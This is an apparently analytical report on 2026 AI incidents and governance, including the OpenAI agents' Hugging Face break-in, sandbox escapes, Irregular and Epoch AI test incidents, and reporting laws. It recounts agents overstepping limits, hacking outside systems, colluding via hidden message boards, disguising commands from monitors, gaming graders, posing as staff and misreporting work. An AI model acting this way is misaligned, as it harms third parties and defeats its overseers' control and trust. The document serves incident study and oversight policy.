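A developer can also stop training or testing a model, which disrupts research but lets customers keep the products they already have. OpenAI did this twice in the summer and autumn of 2026.

OpenAI first paused work because its agents had broken into Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold. Immediately after the break-in, the company stopped its frontier models from working in research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited, safer way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately to decide whether it could resume. After the two-week halt to reinforcement learning, OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, but still held back some smaller experiments.

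Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of hacking concerns. Experts quoted in Fortune (2026) put the computing bill for investigating the break-in alone at between $4 million and $15 million, and OpenAI acknowledged delays to its research. But work on customer products continued, so the company could pause without giving up its current sales.

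The new requirements included stronger barriers between risky work and the internet. In September, a research model still used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models again. This time it tested the repairs by having teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found ways to communicate across barriers meant to keep them apart.

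OpenAI fixed the flaws that had been found, barred internet access, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a compression program that many websites use. Its maintainers had corrected the error in February without knowing it was a security problem, but had not yet released a new version, so the pause also helped people outside the company.

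In the statement quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI said it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. This claim is limited because it allows for routes that are difficult or that a monitor would notice. It also depends on the monitors, and the evidence about them is mixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a separate review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The company announced that training had resumed on 23 October, three weeks after the event, so the public could not question its reasons beforehand.

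### Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra during its September pause. It had intended to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, dates the company's confirmation to 28 September, a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model tended to overstep its tasks and misreport its work, and it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not identify.

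OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 instead of repairing it in public, so no condition for resuming applied. Cancelling the model was also easier than recalling it would have been, because no customer had yet built anything on it and the September version of Astra remained on sale.

OpenAI has not made clear what standard a model must meet to be released. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that in safety and alignment "there's a trade-off". OpenAI does not seem to require that a new model do no worse than the one it replaces, since GPT-6.2, which it released in November, was also more likely than September's Astra to leave out obstacles when it reported on its work. Perhaps GPT-6.2 did so less often than GPT-6.1, or was better in other ways. If OpenAI had published in advance how much worse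 a model could be and still be released, outsiders could have checked whether it applied the same standard to GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2.

### Why a repaired model needs fresh tests

When the email company changes how its agent handles invitations, replaying the 90 tasks that went wrong isn't enough to show that the agent can resist new attacks. The engineers designed the change using those tasks, so the agent should pass even if they only blocked the particular phrases in the invitations, and an attacker would soon use other phrases.

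A better method is to keep some failures away from the engineers. Suppose the company gives them 70 of the tasks and withholds the other 20. If the repaired agent gets all 20 right, the company can be 95% confident only that the repair works on at least about 86% of similar cases. If the 20 also involve invitations, the test shows whether the repair works for new invitations, but not whether it works for attached documents. To test the repair more widely, the company should withhold whole types of attack and bring in testers who have not seen how the repair works. It also has to replace the withheld tasks once the engineers have learned from them, because the next repair could be tuned to those as well.

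OpenAI did something like this before releasing Astra. It checked that the model's safeguards still stopped every jailbreak found in earlier testing, then began a new round of attacks with its latest automated attackers. Retesting old jailbreaks can show whether a fix still works, but developers need new attacks to find out whether it covers more than the cases that prompted it. Anthropic's 99% figure for the new Fable 5 classifier is evidence about a known case, since it concerns the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic also opened a programme for outsiders to submit new jailbreaks, which may help it learn more about how well the classifier works on other techniques.

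A retest must also look for new faults. The Fable 5 classifier flags more harmless requests in ordinary programming than the old safeguards did. OpenAI tested several changes to GPT-4o separately and found each beneficial, but it believes they may have produced the flattery in combination. The developer therefore has to retest the complete model, including the things it used to do well, and not only the repaired part.

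### Approving changes in advance

Full retesting and approval take time, so requiring a regulator's permission for every update is a serious problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a partial solution for medical devices that contain AI. Normally a manufacturer must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

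Suppose a program looks for tumours in chest X-rays, and its maker wants to retrain it every three months on images from more hospitals. The plan could require each new version to find at least as many tumours as the current one in a set of images kept out of training, with no more false alarms. A version that failed would not be released. If the maker wanted the program to look for broken ribs as well, the maker would need to submit a new application, because the plan has to keep the device within its intended use.

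A plan of this kind for AI models would have many of the features this approach calls for. The developer would commit to its tests before seeing the results, and could make routine repairs without waiting for a committee. Such a plan would suit a change with a narrow purpose, such as an update to a filter. In the Fable 5 case, a plan could have allowed the model to stay available after a narrow jailbreak while Anthropic installed a new classifier, provided the classifier passed agreed tests by a fixed date.

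A general-purpose model, however, has no single intended use that could limit the changes. The FDA's experience is also with simpler systems. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) counts more than 1,250 authorised devices with AI by early 2025, 76% in radiology and none generative. Most perform one narrow task that reviewers can still assess. A plan for ChatGPT in early 2025 might well have permitted regular updates to the model's personality, subject to OpenAI's usual tests. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users did well on those tests, so under such a plan OpenAI would have released it with a regulator's approval.

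A plan for such models should therefore limit how much can change at once and require the developer to release each change in stages and keep the previous version ready to restore. The FDA can also recall a device or withdraw its authorisation, which gives manufacturers a reason not to abuse their plans. A developer of AI models could voluntarily write a similar plan, but could then rewrite it when it became inconvenient.

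### What makes reversal hard

Customers had no warning before Fable 5 was suspended. According to Anthropic, the model had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's other models remained available, but a business that had built a product around Fable 5 could not be sure the product would work with another model, because instructions written for one model can give poor results with another. Returning to an older version can also reintroduce a security flaw that the newer one had fixed.

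Developers can make reversal less disruptive by sending only the affected requests to an earlier model. When the Fable 5 classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to the older Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Fable 5 still handles the customer's other requests. This works when the fault is confined to requests the developer can recognise. It would not have helped with GPT-4o's flattery, which could appear in almost any conversation.

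Lost revenue is a harder problem, because a company that suspends a model loses sales immediately and some customers may move to a rival permanently. Much of the harm from leaving the model in use may fall on third parties, such as the people who receive the email agent's stray messages. The company therefore has reason to wait for stronger evidence than those people would want. If every developer had to act on the same trigger, a company that followed it would lose less business to competitors. This is a good reason to adopt a shared scale of severity, although companies that draft one together all have an interest in setting the triggers high.

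Users can also become attached to a model. OpenAI noticed that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that it restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI had not withdrawn GPT-4o for safety reasons, but complaints could also lead a developer to reverse a withdrawal made for safety, particularly if the model's fault is one that users enjoy, such as flattery.

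A developer can find out how serious these obstacles are before it needs to reverse a deployment. The email company could return 50 customers to the earlier version in an ordinary week and time the switch. It would also learn whether the old version still runs and which customers' work breaks. If the switch takes four days, the company has to count four days of harm for every fault it expects to correct this way, and admit fewer customers until it can switch faster.

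## Investigating an incident

The email company traced its fault by reading 90 messages. An agent that escapes from a test may leave more than a million log entries, and it may have altered some of them. The company investigating the escape may itself be to blame. That company has to establish what happened, why, and whether it can safely start again.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) sets out how to investigate an incident. It was published by three American agencies, NIST (national standards), NSA (signals intelligence) and CISA (civilian cybersecurity). It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

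### What counts as an incident

A control incident occurs when an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that break its operator's explicit or implicit limits. The event counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable risk of an incident but did not become one.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. The email agent's 90 stray messages would mostly fall outside the definition, because the agent was following instructions that strangers had hidden in calendar invitations. Investigators would look for whoever planted those instructions. If the agent had decided on its own to write to an unapproved supplier to finish a task faster, that could be a control incident, and investigators would ask why it ignored its limits.

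The agencies also distinguish control incidents, which an AI system causes, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system. An agent that hacks another company causes both, but one that makes an unauthorised payment may cause only a control incident. The word "significant" leaves a lot to judgement, so the guidance tells organisations to decide in advance how to score severity.

### The ten practices

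The guidance groups ten practices into five stages. The table gives an example of each, based partly on the summary in National Law Review.

| Stage | Practice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give agents only the access their task needs, and block unintended channels between them |
| Prepare | 2. Staff readiness | Run drills, and give outsiders a way to report problems |
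| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, the software around it, the host machines and the network |
| Detect | 4. Checking the monitors | Attack the monitors on purpose, and keep agents away from the logs |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Keep time-stamped records that agents cannot alter |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop the agents involved and pause similar ones |
| Recover | 7. Containment | Test the repaired controls before restarting |
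| Report | 8. Affected parties | Send timelines and transcripts to the victims' own investigators |
| Report | 9. Government | Meet legal duties, then volunteer details of incidents and near misses |
| Report | 10. The public | Share information, preferably after an independent forensic audit |

People can easily destroy evidence by accident, because the obvious response to a runaway agent is to delete it. The fifth practice is for developers to keep the model's weights, the intermediate versions saved during training, the test environment, the network logs, and the actions that the system refused. With the weights and the environment, investigators can rerun the model in the same situation and change one condition at a time, which is the best way to test a suspected cause. Intermediate versions can show when in training a behavior appeared. Humans should verify the key facts, and models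 from a different family should cross-check them, presumably because a related model might share the faults under investigation.

Before restarting, the developer should rebuild its systems from copies it knows to be clean, repair the flaws that the agent used, and check that the monitors and shutdown controls work. It should verify that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. It should also record what risk remains and why it accepted that risk. If the incident happened during training, the recovery must not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect.

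These practices are voluntary, though National Law Review expects them to become the benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. It also warns that keeping so many records can conflict with duties to protect privacy and delete data. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does include victims in its eighth practice, but most of the others concern the organisation that runs the agents. A company that discovers a break-in may not know whose agent was responsible, or even that it was an agent. SANS, a security training organisation, suggests that companies have a plan for a breach caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their own customers.

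### The breach of Hugging Face

The guidance followed a summer of such incidents. The best documented is the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its customer versions have. Each agent worked in its own sandbox and was not supposed to have internet access, but all the agents could fetch software packages from a shared internal server.

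OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives this sequence:

- **8 May:** During training, an agent that needs files it cannot reach tries to get online through the package server, and fails.
- **12 May:** Another agent leaves a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents find such notes, and the server becomes a message board.
- **26 May:** Agents get online through the server. At around this time an internal team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access.
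- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Responders trace it to ExploitGym agents that are using the message board, but advise that the test does not have to stop.
- **4–7 July:** The agents' activity crashes the server. Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of it, and rebuild it. Hacking tests resume on 7 July.
- **8 July:** Agents get online again and start a new message board.
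- **11–13 July:** Using login details that people had left exposed online, together with flaws in Hugging Face's software, agents break into its production systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it.
- **19–21 July:** Another alarm leads OpenAI to agents attacking its own systems. On 20 July it links its agents to Hugging Face, and it says so publicly the next day.

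OpenAI linked the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face partly by luck. The alarm on 19 July was about an attack on OpenAI's own computers that had not contributed to the break-in. While investigating it, responders found login details for Hugging Face among files the agents had stored, and called the company. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of those logins, and its own records contained the name of OpenAI's package server. By then the break-in had been over for a week. On 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

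Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes how the company reconstructed about 17,600 logged events with an open-weight model on its own hardware, because the safeguards on commercial models could not distinguish its investigators from an attacker. Hugging Face concluded that an agent had gained administrator control over parts of its internal systems. Agents had also downloaded four of its private code repositories, but the company found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets.

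### What the investigators examined

OpenAI investigated its systems, the models' training and its own response, and hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check key findings. It also invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's report (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

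The investigators read, mostly with the help of AI, about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and some 700 of them joined the attack. A few agents handed out assignments to the rest, and some sabotaged their own tasks to get information for the others. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in anyway, because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help their peers.

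The two reports differ on why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers within hours. The agents believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way, so they broke in mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The difference matters for the fix, because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them. Hugging Face's investigators saw no wish to do damage, and Fortune (2026) quotes one of them, Adrien Carreira, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

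The agents' interest in the grader also made the evidence less reliable. They developed a way to run one command while their transcript showed another, and Wijk and colleagues found signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The cases the researchers found were small trials, but they could not rule out larger ones that were harder to see. Another weakness is that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. The American guidance, published two months later, recommends a cross-check by a model from another family, for this or a similar reason.

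### Causes in the model, the test and the company

OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. During training, some agents earned rewards for cheating. One was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it, but it found a way to reach the original and copied it. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model, it found that agents had probed forbidden parts of the environment more as training went on. Agents communicated without permission at roughly the same rate throughout, but they increasingly shared information they should not have.

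These trends make training a plausible cause, but they do not show how much it contributed. To measure that, OpenAI would have to compare this model with one trained in the same way but without the faulty rewards. Wijk and colleagues could not run even simple experiments on the research model, because OpenAI had locked it away and said that even its own researchers could not use it. Locking up a dangerous model is sensible, but investigators also need a secure way to run it.

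The evidence about the test is stronger. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had more time to reason. They could communicate through the package server because OpenAI had given many of them the same login.

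OpenAI found that models could become more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym when it gave them the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' versions use. This is close to a controlled experiment, but OpenAI calls such results preliminary. The research model may also not have been tested, because OpenAI had stopped all use of it by 25 July. The finding is better evidence of how to prevent such attacks than of what caused them.

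The organisational causes are the easiest to understand. On 27 June the monitoring tool worked and the responders correctly identified what the agents were doing, but they let the test continue. The leaders responsible for incident response did not learn how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents OpenAI's report as an account of several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI writes only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

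The restart on 7 July was a second mistake. OpenAI had removed the shared login from new tasks and blocked the routes that agents had used to take over the server. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. The server would therefore probably have passed a replay of the earlier incident, but within about a day agents were online again through a different flaw. As with any repaired model, OpenAI needed to test the server against new attacks as well as old ones. It had also kept the same research model, which had done part of its training while the message board and the internet connection were available and may already have learned to look for ways around the server.

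### Which repairs outsiders can check

The repair to the package server's software is the easiest to verify. OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog, which makes the software, and helped the company reproduce them and check the patches. Other users of the software can install the patches and test them. Hugging Face controls its own systems, so it can confirm that it closed the two routes into them.

OpenAI says that it disabled ExploitGym, removed the package server from its research environment and put risky agents behind two separate layers of network controls. Outsiders would need access inside the company to check any of this. A later configuration error, in September, tested the network controls by giving a research model limited internet access. The changes to training, such as more rewards for good conduct, are even harder to verify. They should reduce future misbehaviour, but detected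 misbehaviour would also fall if a model had learned to hide it better.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Outsiders could test this by running the monitor on the stored transcripts. But OpenAI already had an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and the people who received it decided to carry on. OpenAI's 30-minute rule, which makes staff pause when they are still unsure about a serious alarm, is therefore the more relevant fix. The June alarm was true, so the responders would have had to pause the test if the rule had treated it as serious. An auditor could check whether OpenAI follows the rule by comparing the times of alarms and pauses.

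### What the investigations left out

OpenAI chose the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. They agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse under other conditions. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in cases they point out.

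A short investigation was still valuable because it established the scale and motive within weeks. The Decoder reports that METR thinks an inquiry covering the root causes could take weeks or months. The inquiry would have to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes address it.

Other outsiders have since partly answered the question about a pattern. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents were using a public security website to get around internet restrictions from at least 6 March, two months before OpenAI's agents began leaving each other notes. It links at least some of this activity to groups of agents that others had attributed to OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller,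 an independent researcher, found signs of agents probing Hugging Face's network on 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the event, but its report mentions only an agent using somebody's exposed login to look for a file. There is no evidence that the May probing led to a breach.

*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki to exchange messages, and that the company kept quiet about it for weeks. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites and found unauthorised edits by OpenAI's agents too, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026). These discoveries make the behaviour at Hugging Face look much less rare than OpenAI had suggested. The company had called it an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

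### One fault at several companies

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during hacking tests. The tests took place at Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for several developers, so a mistake there could affect all of them. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular explains that its engineers had invented a company for the models to attack, whose name happened to match a real internet domain. They normally check for such matches but missed this one. The models had internet access, and although most runs stayed inside the simulation, a few models targeted the real domain.

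Meta then reported that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had escaped during the same test and hacked a company. Risky Bulletin took this as a sign that the industry lacks the tools to monitor its models even in closed tests. Google later disclosed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. In TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*, Irregular says this was "the same issue", not a separate incident, and that it notified the developers in late July.

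That may be true of the cause, but each company whose systems a model entered had its own incident. Google's case came before the July tests in which Meta's and Anthropic's models escaped, so noticing it in May could have prevented those escapes. An investigation limited to one developer's models can miss a fault with its supplier. The guidance's advice to check similar agents should therefore extend to other customers of the same evaluator.

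### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, an evaluation company, was studying how agents behave when they cannot complete a task. It asked them for the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist and told them never to give up. On 20 October about 40 agents began searching for the answers on the website of Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath. Epoch AI noticed the agents and set up a decoy and a hotline for them to write to its staff. In three hours it received 36,411 requests to the decoy and 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch AI employees. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, an Italian news report, describes the incident.

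Trajectory Labs discovered this when it read the transcripts, and told Epoch AI the next morning. The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the website. On 23 October some agents worked out that they were on a copy and returned to the real website. According to GeekWeek's Polish report *Niewinny asystent?*, Epoch AI consented to further tests from 26 October, and Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety testing on 2 November. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* states that the agents accessed no private data.

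Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI did not verify this. If that is right, the tests roughly replicated the conditions OpenAI described, with another company's model. The task was impossible, the agents were persistent, and they again built a message board, this time in a shared store of software packages. The tests had no comparison group with solvable tasks, so nobody can say how much each condition mattered. They also show how slowly published lessons spread, because OpenAI had described the same weakness in its own package server two months earlier.

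### When the author is at fault

Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI published accounts of the incident on 13 November, though no regulator had required them to. Trajectory Labs admitted that it had run tests without Epoch AI's consent and that its oversight had lapsed when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch AI proposed that evaluators get informed consent before a test, monitor it while it runs and report fully afterwards. Neely (2026) argues in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that each organisation stayed honest because it was certain the other would publish too. Neely concedes that two reports are limited evidence for this and that both organisations had reputations to protect.

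The argument is convincing where the victim has its own records. If Trajectory Labs had understated the number of requests, Epoch AI could have shown this from its server logs. Hugging Face could likewise check OpenAI's account of what its agents did inside Hugging Face, but only OpenAI could reveal the decision of 27 June. Such an admission is fairly credible because it harms the company that makes it, but it does not prove that the company has admitted everything.

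Readers can also look at how an account changes. OpenAI and Hugging Face both revised theirs. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that a dated correction supports an author's credibility because it preserves what people knew at each point, and that a silent change would damage that credibility. Who finds the error also matters. OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them, which gives readers reason to suspect there are more.

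A complete count is another good sign. When the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents had exceeded the limits of its tests in July, it reported 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs and identified the models responsible. Readers can work out that about 8% of runs went wrong, and can ask to see the other 112. They can't judge how common the behaviour is from an account that describes only the worst run.

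These checks work best when the victim is alert and technically skilled, as Epoch AI and Hugging Face were. The German wiki was dormant when OpenAI's agents took it over, so nobody there was likely to notice them or write a second account of the incident.

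## Reporting incidents

In most incidents, only the developer knows that an AI system was involved, so everyone else depends on the developer to report it. After finding the 90 stray messages, the email company could tell its customers, the strangers who received the messages, a regulator, other developers whose agents read calendar invitations, or nobody. A customer who was told could change a leaked password, and another developer could test its own agent on invitations before anyone attacked it.

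*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. It divides the design of a reporting system into seven choices: its purpose, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident count, whether events that harmed nobody count, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report is made. The AI laws passed so far deal mostly with which incidents count and how quickly to report them.

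### What three laws require

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Reportable events | Death or injury from tampering with a model or losing control of it, catastrophic harm, and some deception by a model | Essentially the same | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, violations of fundamental rights, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure |
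| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | State authorities | The European Commission's AI Office |

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. Illinois has passed a law with the same 72-hour reporting limit as New York's. But *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds that no escape by an AI agent has yet clearly met the definition that all three states use. A shorter reporting deadline would have no effect on events that don't meet that definition.

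California officials said in September that the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is unsurprising, because under the statute, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody and did far less damage than that.

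The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. This provision fits the breach better, since some agents had disguised their commands. However, the deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames the governor's veto of his broader bill, SB 1047. OpenAI also wants a stronger law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose confidential information. That description fits the Hugging Face breach almost exactly. But a developer could monitor for such conduct without reporting it to the state, so the reporting threshold would have to change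 as well.

### Was the breach reportable in Europe?

The EU's definition of a "serious incident", quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), does not mention cybersecurity breaches, but the reporting deadlines for the most capable general-purpose models do. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* (act legal) lists deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, with updates every four weeks. The Commission has also issued guidance that includes cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that it isn't binding.

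Lawyers and analysts therefore disagree about whether the breach was reportable. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Lawfare, 2026), Hannes Bastians and Herbosch conclude that it was, but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably did not cover even this breach, because it caused none of the listed harms.

It is also unclear when the duty to report covers incidents during testing. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* argues that the Act applies once a model escapes its test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On this reading, the duty depends partly on whom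 the agents attack. If an unreleased model broke into a company with no European customers, its developer might not have to report it, even though the same controls had failed.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their July incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October the AI Office decided that their voluntary accounts were insufficient and asked both companies for more information about security, outside evaluations and monitoring.

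The EU also has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft guidance for assuming that one system causes one incident on one occasion. It cites pricing programs in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another and raised prices without an explicit agreement. The Hugging Face attack would also fit that assumption badly, since about 700 agents took part after weeks of smaller breaches.

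### When the clock starts

All these deadlines depend on when the clock starts. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes at least three clocks. Three cases disclosed in September and October 2026 show how much time can pass between an event, its detection and the notice to those affected.

| Case | Event | Developer detected it | Developer gave notice |
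|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
| Visa forms on a State Department website | May and August | Late September | 8 October |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | August | Mid-September |

The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic was using to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid filling in forms. On a police page about an unsolved murder, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The website treated the tip as spam, so it never reached the detectives.

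Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* quotes the police as calling the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to report it. A rule requiring a report within 72 hours of detection would have shortened the 81-day delay by only six days. The police could hardly have discovered the problem sooner, because the tip looked as if a person had written it.

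In another test, Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The practice version did not work, so the model found the real website and submitted the form there. Anthropic did not name the agency, but Hoefer says the case involved 20 visa applications that the State Department received. All 20 were incomplete and the department processed none, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

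Reports disagree about when an Anthropic AI agent submitted 20 US visa applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates them all to 2026. Depending on which report is right, Anthropic went without noticing most of them for either more than a year or less than two months. It has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably detects such behaviour.

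In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent got into a portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI waited about a month after discovering this to tell the government, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation.

Developers reasonably worry about short deadlines. In slides included in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, warns against timelines too short for thorough analysis. The EU's rules for high-risk systems address this by allowing an incomplete first report, followed by a complete one, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. Australian officials needed to know quickly that an agent had been inside the portal, but they could have waited longer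 to learn why.

Reporting deadlines that start when a company detects an incident also give it a reason not to look for one. Anthropic found most of its cases because it began reviewing transcripts in July, first from hacking tests and then from other tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. A company that never read those transcripts would have had nothing to report. A law could fix this by requiring developers to check their logs within a set time and treating failure to check as a violation in itself.

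### What governments did next

Anthropic published its findings on 9 October, and the White House responded the same day. Its new Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately, notify those affected and repair the harm. According to PJ Media, the task force called this process "not optional". TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* adds that the task force said it would not tolerate late reports but did not specify penalties or means of enforcement.

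A few days later, at its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents. The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA released their voluntary guidance, with channels for reporting both incidents and near misses. Companies face considerable political pressure to report, but at the end of November Fischer and Presta could still find no federal law that clearly required them to report an escape.

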